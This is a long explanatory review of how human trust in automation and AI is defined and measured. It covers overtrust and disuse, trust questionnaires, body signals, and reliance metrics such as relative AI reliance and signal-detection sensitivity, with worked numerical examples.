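# Measuring Calibrated Trust in AI Systems: Overtrust, Disuse and the Effect of Disclosure

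## What does it mean for trust in a machine to be calibrated?

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, developed the idea to explain failures in cockpits, ships and factories where automation had taken over part of a job. Operators let an automatic system's errors pass when they trusted it too much and went without its help when they trusted it too little. The idea now shapes much of the research on decisions people make with AI support. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call it the dominant framing of that field, though they think researchers stretch it too far.

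### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people who operate automated systems, gives one of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving it in control. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs a given task in given conditions.

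Trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. Lee and See draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the time available also affect reliance. A person can therefore rely on a system without fully trusting it, as many programmers do. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work within the past year. *AI Coding Becomes Routine*, published by the Japanese trade site @IT (2026), reports that 96% of them did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. At least 48% of the sample therefore did not always check code they did not fully trust, since 52% did not always check and only 4% had full trust.

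Sonar has an interest in that finding, and a lack of full trust is milder than distrust. But a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow had similar results. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents use AI tools or plan to, and that 46% actively distrust the tools' accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them fall into both groups.

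People can also trust a machine without using it. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes a driver who says they trust the car's navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but stays on the usual road. An operator who thinks highly of an aid can still be right never to use it. An autopilot or a software assistant saves its user some work but adds the work of programming it and switching it on and off. Kirlik argued in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (1993) that this added work can outweigh the benefit.

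When a system fails and nobody notices, people's trust in it no longer matches its trustworthiness. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew still trusted the system and did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

The other much-cited definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, treats trust as an intention to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, rather than as an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues combine the two definitions, proposing that people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. Philosophers define trust more strictly, and *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) holds that it includes a moral commitment that plain reliance lacks. The narrower definition of trust as an attitude is the useful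 one for studying calibration, because researchers can compare the performance a person expects with how the machine actually performs.

### Misuse and disuse

Seven years before Lee and See's review, *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. The paper also describes abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people who still have to work in it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

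The crew of the *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system, while a January 1987 railway accident shows what disuse can look like. A Conrail locomotive ran past signals into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and the collision killed at least 15 people. Federal investigators found tape over a whistle in the cab that could have warned the engineer to slow down. Train crews sometimes muffled the whistle because it annoyed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987), though the engineer denied taping it. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They write that false alarms often arise because whoever sets the alarm's sensitivity ignores how rare the event it warns of is.

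Whether a person misuses or disuses an aid depends on how well they would do without it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, defines disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring more gain or less loss than one's own judgment, and misuse as relying on it when one's own judgment would do better. An aid that errs a third of the time is therefore worth using for someone who errs half of the time.

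They also describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. The students saw a detection program's answers only after giving their own. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the program's. Even among students whom the experimenters had told that the program did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, the researchers analysed the students' written reasons and found that 23% had said they trusted the program less than themselves. People do not always know or report the reasons for their choices, but this figure suggests that disuse does not always reflect low trust.

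### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See show the relationship between trust and trustworthiness on a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is undertrust, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See called the region below the diagonal "distrust", but more recent work such as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) uses "undertrust", which is clearer because distrust of a bad system is well calibrated.

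*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that tracks calibration while people use an AI system, subtracts the system's estimated trustworthiness from the person's estimated trust at a given moment. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it counts as overtrust when positive and undertrust when negative. A designer can set the threshold lower where the risks are higher. The subtraction only works if both quantities are on the same scale, and measuring trust, by questionnaire or otherwise, is a separate problem.

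A small average gap between trust and capability can hide large errors, so Lee and See add resolution, meaning how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose that a car's camera system recognises 95% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night, and that its driver expects 80% by day and 75% at night. If half of the pedestrians appear after dark, the average expectation and the average performance are both 77.5%, and the driver looks perfectly calibrated. But the driver undertrusts the system by 15 points by day and overtrusts it by 15 points at night, when the error matters most. The driver's trust has poor resolution because it falls by only 5 points at night, while the system's performance falls by 35.

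Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system and to particular times. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each component or mode of a system as much as it deserves. People can do this. Lee and See report experiments on simulated plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. With high temporal specificity, trust also falls when fog or a faulty sensor degrades the system and rises when conditions improve. With low temporal specificity, trust follows only the system's long-run record.

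These properties make a single overall level of trust a poor target. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, argues that users should recognise when a system is reliable and when it is not, and adapt their behaviour accordingly, whatever their average level of trust. Survey answers also vary with the conditions stated in the question. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey drew about 30,900 responses, and @IT, in *Neither Python nor SQL*, reports that nearly half of the respondents trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions.

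### One watch, two levels of trust

The right level of trust in a single device can vary widely. Suppose a watch screens 10,000 people for an irregular heartbeat, and 200 of them have it. The watch is right 95% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who do not.

| | Irregular heartbeat | Regular heartbeat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
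| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

An alert is correct in 190 of 680 cases (28%), while the absence of an alert is correct in 9,310 of 9,320 (99.9%). Most alerts are wrong because healthy wearers outnumber ill ones 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among the healthy produces more alerts than a 95% detection rate among the ill.

A wearer who has heard that the watch is "95% accurate", and trusts it to that degree, overtrusts its alerts by 67 percentage points and undertrusts the absence of an alert by about 5. Trust of 28% would be right for the alerts but far too low for their absence. No single level of trust in the watch can be calibrated for both, so the wearer needs a separate level for each.

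The right levels of trust also depend on who wears the watch. If 2,000 of the 10,000 wearers had the condition, as might happen in a heart clinic, the same watch would give 1,900 true alerts and 400 false ones, so an alert would be right 83% of the time. Parasuraman applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds.

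Acting on an alert can be right even though calibrated trust in it is low. A wearer's chance of having the condition is 2% before an alert and 28% after it, and that increase justifies the small inconvenience of a proper heart recording. Wisniewski and colleagues argue more generally that whether someone should rely on a system depends on what is likely to happen with it compared with what is likely to happen without it. A person can therefore judge a system's trustworthiness accurately and still make the wrong choice, for instance by misjudging the risk of going without it. This is one reason researchers also measure appropriate reliance directly, from people's decisions.

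Benk and Sokol raise a more basic difficulty, which is that calibration requires a right answer to score the machine against and a benchmark that doesn't change. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming, whose app correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to believe the app about the distance, but distance was only part of what mattered. Many medical decisions are similar. Whether to operate or wait depends partly on what the patient wants, and that may change as the options are discussed. The objection is weaker for the watch, because a later heart recording can settle whether an alert was true, and Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for problems that well defined.

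### Devices that advise and devices that act

An AI-enabled medical device is a product that regulators treat as a medical device and whose function depends on a machine-learning model. Some of these devices give advice and leave the decision to a clinician, such as software that marks suspected tumours on a scan. In others, the model acts directly, for example by setting the dose in an insulin pump or controlling the knee of a powered artificial leg.

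This difference affects how a user can develop calibrated trust. Lee and See point out that people can observe a system that supplies information without relying on it, and can divide their attention between its output and the raw data. A radiologist, for example, can read the scan first and look at the software's marks afterwards. When a system carries out actions, its operator can see how it performs only by handing over control. Trust does not fully recover after an unreliable controller improves, and Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who have returned to manual control no longer see it work. Similarly, a patient who has gone back to setting insulin doses by hand gets no new evidence from the pump about whether to switch it on again.

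## What can questionnaires and body signals reveal about trust?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. They infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) reviews all three groups of methods. Counting how often people accept or reject advice measures reliance. Questionnaires and body signals come closer to measuring the attitude itself, but to tell whether trust is calibrated, researchers must still compare the result with the system's trustworthiness.

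### Two scales for one word

Jian and colleagues published a widely used trust scale in 2000. They developed it without a particular theory of trust, by asking people to describe trust, rate how closely words related to trust or distrust, and judge how similar pairs of these words were. The resulting scale has 12 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it. The other seven are positive, for example that the system is dependable. Researchers often reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into a single trust score.

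Chancey and colleagues based their 2017 scale on Lee and See's theoretical framework, in which people's trust depends on a system's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They adapted statements from an older questionnaire about computers to cover all three. The performance items cover whether the system works reliably, and the process items cover whether the respondent understands how it behaves. The purpose items cover faith, such as believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct.

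Jian's and Chancey's scales measure rather different things. Researchers compared them using answers from 129 students who had worked with an imperfect alarm in four flight-simulation experiments. They used factor analysis, which tests whether people answer certain questions alike, as they should if the questions reflect one underlying attitude. Each scale had the internal structure described in earlier work, but the two were only weakly related. Jian's trust items predicted all three of Chancey's dimensions, with small to medium effects, but the distrust items predicted none.

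Distrust is more than the opposite of trust. People can think well of a system and still be wary of it, which is sensible when a good system sometimes fails. Averaging the answers hides this combination. Someone who gives the top answer to all 12 statements, and so is both trusting and wary, scores 4.5 once the distrust statements are reverse-scored. That is close to the 4.0 scored by someone with no strong feelings who answers 4 throughout.

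The choice of scale can also change an experiment's result. In one of the four experiments, students who had three tasks at once reported more trust on Jian's scale than students who had two, but Chancey's scale showed no difference. All of this evidence comes from students and a simple alarm, so the scales might agree better or worse for a chatbot or an insulin pump. Still, two studies that both report "trust" may not be comparable. The problem is worse when researchers write their own questions without validating them, which *Measurement of Trust in Automation* finds common among newcomers.

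### Why a rating cannot show calibration

A trust rating can't be converted into a percentage and compared with a system's accuracy. Suppose someone gives a system 5 out of 7 for trust, and the system is right 90% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while counting the lowest answer as zero, which is at least as reasonable, gives 67%. Either way the person seems to undertrust the system by about 20 points, although they never said how often they think it is right. The step from 4 to 5 on such a scale is also not necessarily as large as the step from 5 to 6, and some items, such as those about deception, have no counterpart in an accuracy test.

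*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020) reports an aviation experiment in which people rated their trust in a tool for judging weather hazards. The 12-item trust score included five reverse-scored questions about distrust. The tool's accuracy differed across three levels of support, and average trust was 4.02 with baseline support, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. Readers cannot tell from these ratings whether 4.58 was too high, too low or about right for the most accurate version.

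### Asking for an estimate

One way round this is to ask for an estimate that can be compared with the system's actual performance. A researcher asks people how many of the system's next 100 answers will be correct, then subtracts the true figure. An estimate of 95 for a system that gets 80 right is 15 points too high. Yu and colleagues (2019) found that people can make such estimates well for a simple decision aid. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) applies the method to a decision aid with more and less noticeable errors.

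The subtraction works only if the true accuracy figure covers the same kind of case the person has in mind. The watch in the previous section was right for 95% of its wearers but for only 28% of its alerts, so a vague question about its "accuracy" could make a well-informed wearer look badly wrong. Averaging over many people can also hide errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, as they did in the driver's average over day and night.

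Trust also includes a willingness to depend on a system despite possible harm, which an estimate of its accuracy doesn't measure. Two people who both expect 90% accuracy may feel very differently about letting the system set a drug dose.

### Checking whether trust follows reliability

Researchers can also vary a system's reliability and see whether trust rises and falls with it. This works with ordinary rating scales and doesn't require converting trust ratings into units of reliability. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) used an automated aid for screening bags and distinguished three measures of calibration. Perceptual accuracy is how close a person's estimate of the aid's reliability is to its actual reliability at one moment. Perceptual sensitivity is how much that estimate changes when the reliability changes, and trust sensitivity is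 how much the person's trust changes. Measuring either kind of sensitivity requires several measurements from the same person at different levels of reliability.

Merritt and colleagues themselves point out that sensitivity has a weakness, because a person whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting. The table below shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Three imaginary users estimate the accuracy of three systems, which are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time.

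| | System right 60% | System right 70% | System right 80% | Average gap | Average gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 90% | 100% | +20 points | 20 points |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 6.7 points |
| Carla | 40% | 70% | 100% | 0 | 13.3 points |

Ana's estimates correlate perfectly with the true values, but she overestimates every system by 20 points. Ben makes the smallest errors but cannot tell the systems apart. Carla has a perfect correlation and an average gap of zero, but her estimates cover a range three times as wide as the true values. She underestimates the worst system and overestimates the best, each by 20 points. A researcher who reports only one of these figures could present any of the three people as well calibrated.

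### What 96 calibration studies measured

Much of the literature relies on one such figure, often the least informative one. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that measured trust, defined how capable the system was and related the two. The most common method was to compare average trust between people who had used a more reliable system and people who had used a less reliable one. If the first group trusted more, researchers took this as a sign of calibration. Ana and Carla would both pass this test, which shows that people can tell good systems from bad ones but not whether they overtrust both.

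Eleven of the papers used correlations, which Wischnewski and colleagues consider better, though Ana and Carla would pass that test too. Eighteen compared people's behaviour with ideal reliance on the system. That can identify overtrust, but behaviour has causes besides trust, such as a wish to save effort. The review especially advises researchers against the simple comparison of groups. It also concludes that researchers cannot compare trust and capability directly, because they lie on different underlying scales.

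The questionnaires varied across studies, with sixteen using Jian's scale and some using a single question of their own. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study in which ratings at each moment reflected trust better than a rating at the end, and another in which the most recent events affected trust most. A questionnaire given after the session may therefore mainly reflect how the session ended.

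The review found very little evidence on medical devices. Only two of the 96 papers concerned medicine, and none of the studies took place in the field. The review excluded many health papers because the researchers tried to raise trust without assessing whether the system deserved it, and so would have counted growing overtrust as a success.

Researchers have more recently tried to put trust and capability on one scale from the start. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which a player and a software agent sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. The agent can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The player decides what share of the work to hand over, and every 20 pieces the game pauses so the player can rate their trust in the agent. Because trust and capability both range from 0 to 100, one can be subtracted from the other,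 but the shared range does not guarantee that 50% trust is the right amount for an agent with 50% capability.

### Comparing trust and trustworthiness as people work

The 2026 testbed *CRiDiT* shows what can go wrong. While people use a system, it estimates their trust and the system's trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. Fifteen participants worked with a chatbot on tasks in hiring, finance or law, and the testbed logged 144 steps.

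All 15 sessions started in "undertrust", before anyone had used the chatbot. Participants rated their general intention to trust it at just over 5 out of 7, so they were not especially suspicious. But the testbed rescaled questionnaire answers to run from 0 to 1, which turned a 5 into 0.67. The chatbot's starting score was 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. To match that score, a participant would have needed an average answer of 6.55 out of 7. The initial trust estimates averaged 0.658, and the gap between this and 0.925 reflected the rescaling and the benchmark more than any judgment about the chatbot. Some answers may also have been scored in the wrong direction, since greater concern about privacy raised a participant's trust score.

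The later steps are hard to interpret too. In 16 of the 25 cases where a flaw lowered the chatbot's score, the trust estimate did not change. Participants may have missed the flaws, but timing may also explain the result. The chatbot's score fell before participants had seen the flawed answer, while the trust estimate could change only after they had rated it. In one legal session, a flaw opened a gap of 0.384 in the direction of overtrust before the participant had a chance to react. The gap shrank to 0.158 at the next step, once the participant had responded.

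The warning thresholds did not work as intended either. The designers set the strictest one for law, where they judged the risk to be highest, but legal sessions crossed their threshold least often, at 64% of steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance. A gap of a given size evidently did not mean the same thing in each setting. *CRiDiT* proposes, as one remedy, leaving the calibration state undefined until there is evidence of how well the system does the task. That would remove the false initial reading, but it would not show that the two scales match.

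*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) argues that judging the balance between trust and capability gives more insight into why people use automation than measuring it objectively does. For example, a driver may get ready to take over because they expect the car to ask them to. The judgment is reasonable, but whoever makes it still has to know when the car needs help.

### Brain, eyes and skin

Body signals might track trust from second to second without interrupting anyone. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the head. Eye trackers record where people look, and skin conductance rises as they sweat. Few of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed used such measures; two used EEG and two used eye tracking. All of these signals also respond to things other than trust. People sweat when they are excited or exerting themselves, and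 they may watch a machine closely because they distrust it or because the task is hard. *CRiDiT* does not use heart rate for a similar reason, since it reflects stress but not necessarily trust.

Zheng, Han and Li (2025), in *Multimodal Fusion for Trust Assessment in Lower-Limb Rehabilitation*, tested one of these signals, EEG, in 21 patients aged 60 to 85 with impaired leg mobility from two nursing homes in China. The participants walked past obstacles with a cane or walker, climbed stairs and followed a path with handrails, so the devices involved no AI. The researchers recorded EEG at the forehead with a headband, but did not measure skin conductance or track eye movements. They calculated a trust score from the ratio of alpha waves, which they associate with relaxation, to beta waves, which they associate with alertness.

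Participants also answered 12 questions about the devices. Some were reasonable for a walking aid, such as whether it was risky to use, but others were odd, such as whether the device was "interested in understanding my needs and preferences". To check both measures, two researchers who had not seen the EEG or questionnaire results scored each person's behaviour from video. They looked at how well participants followed instructions, how long they took to decide, how much they leaned on the device and how often they adjusted or checked it.

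The EEG score correlated with the behaviour score at 0.55, and the questionnaire score did so at 0.40. With 21 people, the true correlation for EEG could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.8, so EEG may not be the better measure. A model that combined the two reached 0.59, but Zheng and colleagues trained it on the same behaviour scores they compared it with, which favours it.

Individual cases suggest why the signals diverged. One participant had an EEG score of 8 out of 10 but moved slowly and reported little trust. Zheng and colleagues suspect that physical weakness or activity in the forehead muscles distorted the reading. Another participant reported high trust and finished quickly but had a middling EEG score, probably because they were concentrating on their feet. A third described the exercises as very easy, perhaps to make a good impression, but their behaviour and EEG both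 suggested low trust.

Behaviour is itself an imperfect standard for trust, since someone with weak legs may hesitate on the stairs however much they trust the handrail. A forehead sensor cannot show whether people trust a device too much, because that depends on how well the device supports them. Zheng and colleagues did not score this support, so even a perfect match between EEG and behaviour would have shown only how much people trusted the devices.

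### Asking people whether their trust fits

The simplest approach is to ask people to judge their own calibration. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Three of the statements were about whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also believed more strongly that their trust was well calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect link), and those who believed this more strongly reported relying on the system more (0.60).

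Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed or record which ones people had chosen, and warns that the survey captures only perceived calibration. The wording also makes the second link more likely to appear, because one of the three calibration items, "I rely on the system appropriately", is itself about reliance.

People can check their trust only against what they believe about the system. Someone who thinks a system is right 95% of the time, and trusts it to that degree, will report a perfect fit. If the system is right only 70% of the time, they overtrust it by 25 points but can't tell, because they are wrong about its accuracy. People who trust a system may also simply feel sure of their trust, which could explain the link between trust and perceived calibration, a possibility Rehman also raises. More trust would improve true calibration for people who undertrust a good system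 but worsen it for people who already overtrust a poor one.

Rehman therefore advises organisations not to rely on users' self-assessments and suggests occasionally showing users cases where the AI was wrong.

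## How is appropriate reliance computed from people's decisions?

People cannot tell whether their trust in a system is calibrated without knowing how good the system is, so many researchers study decisions instead of attitudes. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. To count how often this happens, researchers need to know the AI's advice, the person's final decision and the correct answer in each case. Most also want to know what the person would have decided alone.

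### Deciding before and after the advice

Researchers usually compute appropriate reliance with the judge-advisor procedure, which comes from psychology experiments on human advice. A participant, the "judge", decides alone, sees a suggestion from an "advisor" and then keeps or changes their answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the procedure with an AI system as the advisor and based two measures on it that many later studies have adopted.

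The first decision lets researchers distinguish reliance from agreement. If a doctor and an AI system both conclude that an X-ray shows no fracture, the doctor may have taken the advice or reached the same answer without it. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct decision or the person would have made the mistake anyway.

For a yes-or-no question, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first decision and the advice agree, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same. In the remaining four, the person either starts out wrong and accepts or rejects correct advice, or starts out right and accepts or rejects wrong advice.

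Other experiments show the case and the advice together and record a single decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study this concurrent design because in many real decisions people don't make a separate judgment before seeing the AI's advice. They also warn that people may stick to their first answer, so the judge-advisor procedure could itself reduce reliance. With the concurrent design, however, researchers don't observe what each person would have decided alone and can only estimate it from a control group that works without AI.

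### Two readers with the same accuracy

Suppose two doctors, reader A and reader B, check the same 200 X-rays for fractures with advice from the same AI system. They make the same first decisions, and neither changes a decision that the AI agrees with.

| First decision and advice | Cases | Reader A finally right | Reader B finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
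| Only the AI right | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Only the reader right | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |

Each reader would have been right in 140 cases (70%) without the AI, and the AI alone is right in 160 (80%). Both readers therefore improve with its help but do no better than the AI alone.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two rates. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, which is 192 of 200 (96%) for reader A and 168 of 200 (84%) for reader B. The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person changed to the AI's answer after first deciding differently. A switched in 52 of 60 such cases (87%) and B in 28 of 60 (47%). The agreement rate understates the difference between the readers because it includes the 140 cases in which each reader's first decision already matched the advice. Neither rate depends on whether the advice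 was right, so neither can show whether reliance was appropriate.

Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios do take this into account. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes them out as fractions:

Relative AI reliance = helpful advice accepted ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = harmful advice resisted ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

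Reader A accepts 36 of 40 helpful suggestions (90%) but resists only 4 of 20 harmful ones (20%). Reader B accepts 24 of the helpful ones (60%) and resists 16 of the harmful ones (80%). Both readers decide correctly in 40 of 60 cases, but A over-relies on the suggestions and B under-relies on them.

Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas explain the tie. In yes-or-no decisions, final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person rightly overrides the AI, minus the share in which they wrongly override it. Reader A is right in 4 of 8 overrides and B in 16 of 32, so both end up as accurate as the AI alone. To do better than the AI, a person has to be right in more than half of their overrides, however many they make.

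Reporting the two ratios separately also shows when a design improves one but worsens the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples accepted helpful advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but they resisted harmful advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the drop in resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 25%.

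A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These gains don't show that people judged the advice better, because the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of it can raise their overall score, even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

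When a decision is a number, such as a drug dose, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure for this called weight of advice, which divides the change in the person's answer by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who starts at 40 units, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Like the switch rate, this measures how much people rely on advice but not whether they should.

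### Telling good advice from bad

Reader A accepts more helpful advice than Reader B, but also more harmful advice. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to distinguish signal from noise from their general readiness to say yes. For AI advice, the signal is a correct suggestion and the noise is a wrong one. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct suggestions that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong suggestions that they accept. When researchers count only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, H equals relative AI reliance and F equals 1 minus relative self-reliance.

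The theory assumes that each suggestion strikes the person as more or less plausible, and that they accept it if it seems plausible enough. Correct suggestions tend to seem more plausible than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap like two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion, c, is the position of the person's cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

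d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice. A negative c means they accept advice readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to accept it.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
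|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 80% | 20% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| Criterion, c | −1.06 | 0.29 |

The two readers need different kinds of help. The AI is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, so the most accurate cut-off leans towards accepting its advice. Under the model, that cut-off is ln(20/40)/d′, or about −0.63 for B. With it, B would accept about 35 of the helpful suggestions and 11 of the harmful ones, and would be right in about 82% of all cases without getting any better at spotting errors. The best cut-off for A would raise accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so A needs to get better at recognising wrong advice.

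A real study would need more data before drawing that conclusion. The 200 X-rays produced only 60 disagreements, so A's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.3 and B's from 0.4 to 1.8, and the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. The difference between their criteria is far too large to be due to chance, so the only firm conclusion is that A accepts advice more readily than B. The formulas also don't work for someone who accepts every suggestion or none, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite.

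Two studies that report d′ may measure different abilities. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present, some with an AI recommendation and some without. d′ there measures how well people detected the theme, so someone who copied every answer from an excellent AI would score very well even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

### Advice compared with independent judgments

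In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to ten existing datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four came from medicine, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopy. The others covered online reviews, faked videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

The AI systems were right 77% of the time, and people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. In those conflicts, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The typical participant was about as poor as reader A at telling good advice from bad, and more reluctant than reader B to accept advice.

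The averages cover datasets that differ widely. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 51% of the time alone and the AI was right 87% of the time, so accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. When they judged whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. On that task, they would have had to get much better at recognising wrong advice to improve by a large amount. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of change in either d′ or c across sixteen further experimental conditions that included explanations from the AI.

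They compared giving people the AI's advice with an arrangement in which nobody sees the AI's answer before deciding. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall, although the smallest difference could easily be due to chance.

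The tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but sided against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with giving people advice, using tie-breakers therefore gained about eight correct answers per 100 cases that advised people would have rejected, and lost about four that they would have kept. Berger and colleagues think advice works poorly both because people are bad at telling right advice from wrong and because they accept too little of it. Their averages suggest that the tie-breakers did better mainly because they were more willing to side with the AI. By the same formulas, the tie-breakers' d′ was about 0.48, only slightly higher than the 0.43 of people who received advice, but their c was about −0.31, compared with 0.63.

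Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement by pairing judgments that people had already made alone, so no one actually acted as a tie-breaker. Someone who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might judge differently. The arrangement also needs a second person in 20 to 49% of cases.

The reliance figures also have limits. In four datasets nobody decided both before and after seeing advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated acceptance by comparing groups. In the colonoscopy data, doctors judged the same videos at least two weeks apart, so some apparent acceptance of advice may have been ordinary inconsistency. The original experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and one used ChatGPT 3.5, which was scored as right on only 52% of headlines. Today's systems are often much better, and Berger and colleagues' model implies that when an AI is much more accurate than people, accepting most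 of its advice can work better than calling in a second person.

### Measuring the loss against a rational decision-maker

All of these measures judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Following advice that has a 90% chance of being right is sensible, but these measures count it as overreliance in the 10% of cases where the advice is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this can lead to contradictions. If people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who look at individual cases often find that most errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people relied on it too much.

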